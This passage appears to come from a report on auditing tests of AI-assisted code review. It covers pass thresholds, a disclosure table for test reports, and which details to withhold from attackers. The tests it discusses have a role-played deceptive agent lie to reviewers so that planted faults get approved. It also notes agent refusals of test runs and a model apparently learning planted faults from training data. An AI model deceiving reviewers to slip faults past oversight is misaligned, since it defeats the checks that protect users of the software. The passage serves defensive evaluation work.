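Some criteria need a numerical threshold. If the library wanted the AI reviewer to stop "most" faulty changes, stopping 34 out of 40 would be enough, but a bank might want it to stop nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues note that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI systems, and there seems to be no agreed catch rate for code review either. The commissioner therefore has to choose a threshold and write it down before the test, because otherwise anyone can decide afterwards that the result was good enough.

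The finding would then give a date, a control, a kind of participant and a result, for example: "From 9 to 13 March, with the settings listed below, the review let through six of 40 faulty changes that a role-played dishonest reviewer had approved." Failures are more conclusive than successes in such a finding. The six failures prove that the control can fail, but if the review had caught all 40 changes, its miss rate could still have been as high as about 7%.

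A test in one week of March also covers only a small part of the year. To judge the whole year, the auditor could repeat the test on dates the reviewers don't expect and check the project's logs for changes to the settings in between. If the settings stayed the same and the results were similar, the auditor could reasonably infer that the control worked much the same way in the other weeks. This inference is weaker for human reviewers, who may be more tired in December than in March even if the settings haven't changed.

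### What a test report should disclose

The EU regulation already requires much of the information a reader would need, including failed attacks, any departures from the plan and the help the testers received. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. Problems in earlier code-review studies suggest reporting other items too, such as the number of invalid runs.

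| The report should state | Because otherwise |
|---|---|
| The criterion and any pass mark, with the date when the testers set them | They could have chosen a standard that they knew the review had met |
| The dates, projects, reviewer models, effort settings and approval rules | Nobody can tell whether the result applies to the review in use today |
| The kind of simulated participant, the model behind it, its permissions and any help it received | A weak deceiver could make the review look strong |
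| What the reviewers knew about the test, and who gave consent | Extra alertness could explain a good result |
| Where the faults came from and how the testers confirmed them | The faults might have been obvious, or harmless |
| The number of runs that the testers planned, that the agent refused, that were invalid and that they scored | Refusals could count as successes for the review |
| The results with and without deception, the false alarms, and how often reviewers named the planted fault | A reviewer that rejects everything would look excellent |
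| Any earlier rounds, and any changes to the plan | The company could repeat the test until it liked the result |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and who could alter the report | Readers couldn't judge its independence |
| What the test left out, and what would make the result out of date | Readers might apply it to other projects or later versions |
| What the company has fixed, and whether anyone tested the fix | Readers might assume that a known weakness had gone |

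The full list matters when someone outside the team will rely on the result, such as a customer deciding whether to trust the company's software. A quick internal exercise meant only to find something to fix doesn't need all of it. If a report can include only a few items, the run counts and the description of the participant are probably the most important, because even an honestly reported catch rate is close to meaningless without them.

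### Keeping details from real attackers

A full report could also help a dishonest contributor. The most dangerous details are the exact wording of lies that worked, the planted faults that reviewers missed, and any gap in the approval rules that the company hasn't closed. The EU regulation counts anything that people could readily use to attack the firm as "sensitive information", along with personal data and business secrets. The authority can ask for reports that leave this information out, which suggests that even a supervisor can do its job without all the details.

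If the public report leaves out the lies and faults, readers have to trust that the lies were convincing and that the faults didn't look fake, as some of the false weapons on airport scanners do. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one. For a code-review test, an independent person could examine the withheld lies and faults and state publicly whether they were realistic. An open-source project may have no board or regulator, so the full report would naturally go to the maintainers who agreed to the test.

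Secrecy also does less to protect commercial AI reviewers. Anyone can pay for one and try out lies on it in private, so a determined attacker may discover its weaknesses without any report. The attacker can't do the same with a company's own staff or internal approval rules, so the case for keeping those details confidential is stronger. Another reason to withhold the planted faults is that later models may learn them in training once they are public, as Opus apparently did with the Django fixes, and the testers would then need to create new ones.

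Publishing after a fix can settle part of the disagreement. Once the library has closed a gap in its approval rules, a description of the gap is much less useful to an attacker but still useful to other projects. A weakness in human judgement is harder to fix, and a lie that worked on one group of maintainers might work on another for years.

Most of the items in the table, such as the number of invalid runs, the funder's name and the date of the test, would probably do little to help an attacker slip a fault past a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company denies them access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. A customer could reasonably do the same when testers cite security as their reason for not reporting how many runs they discarded.
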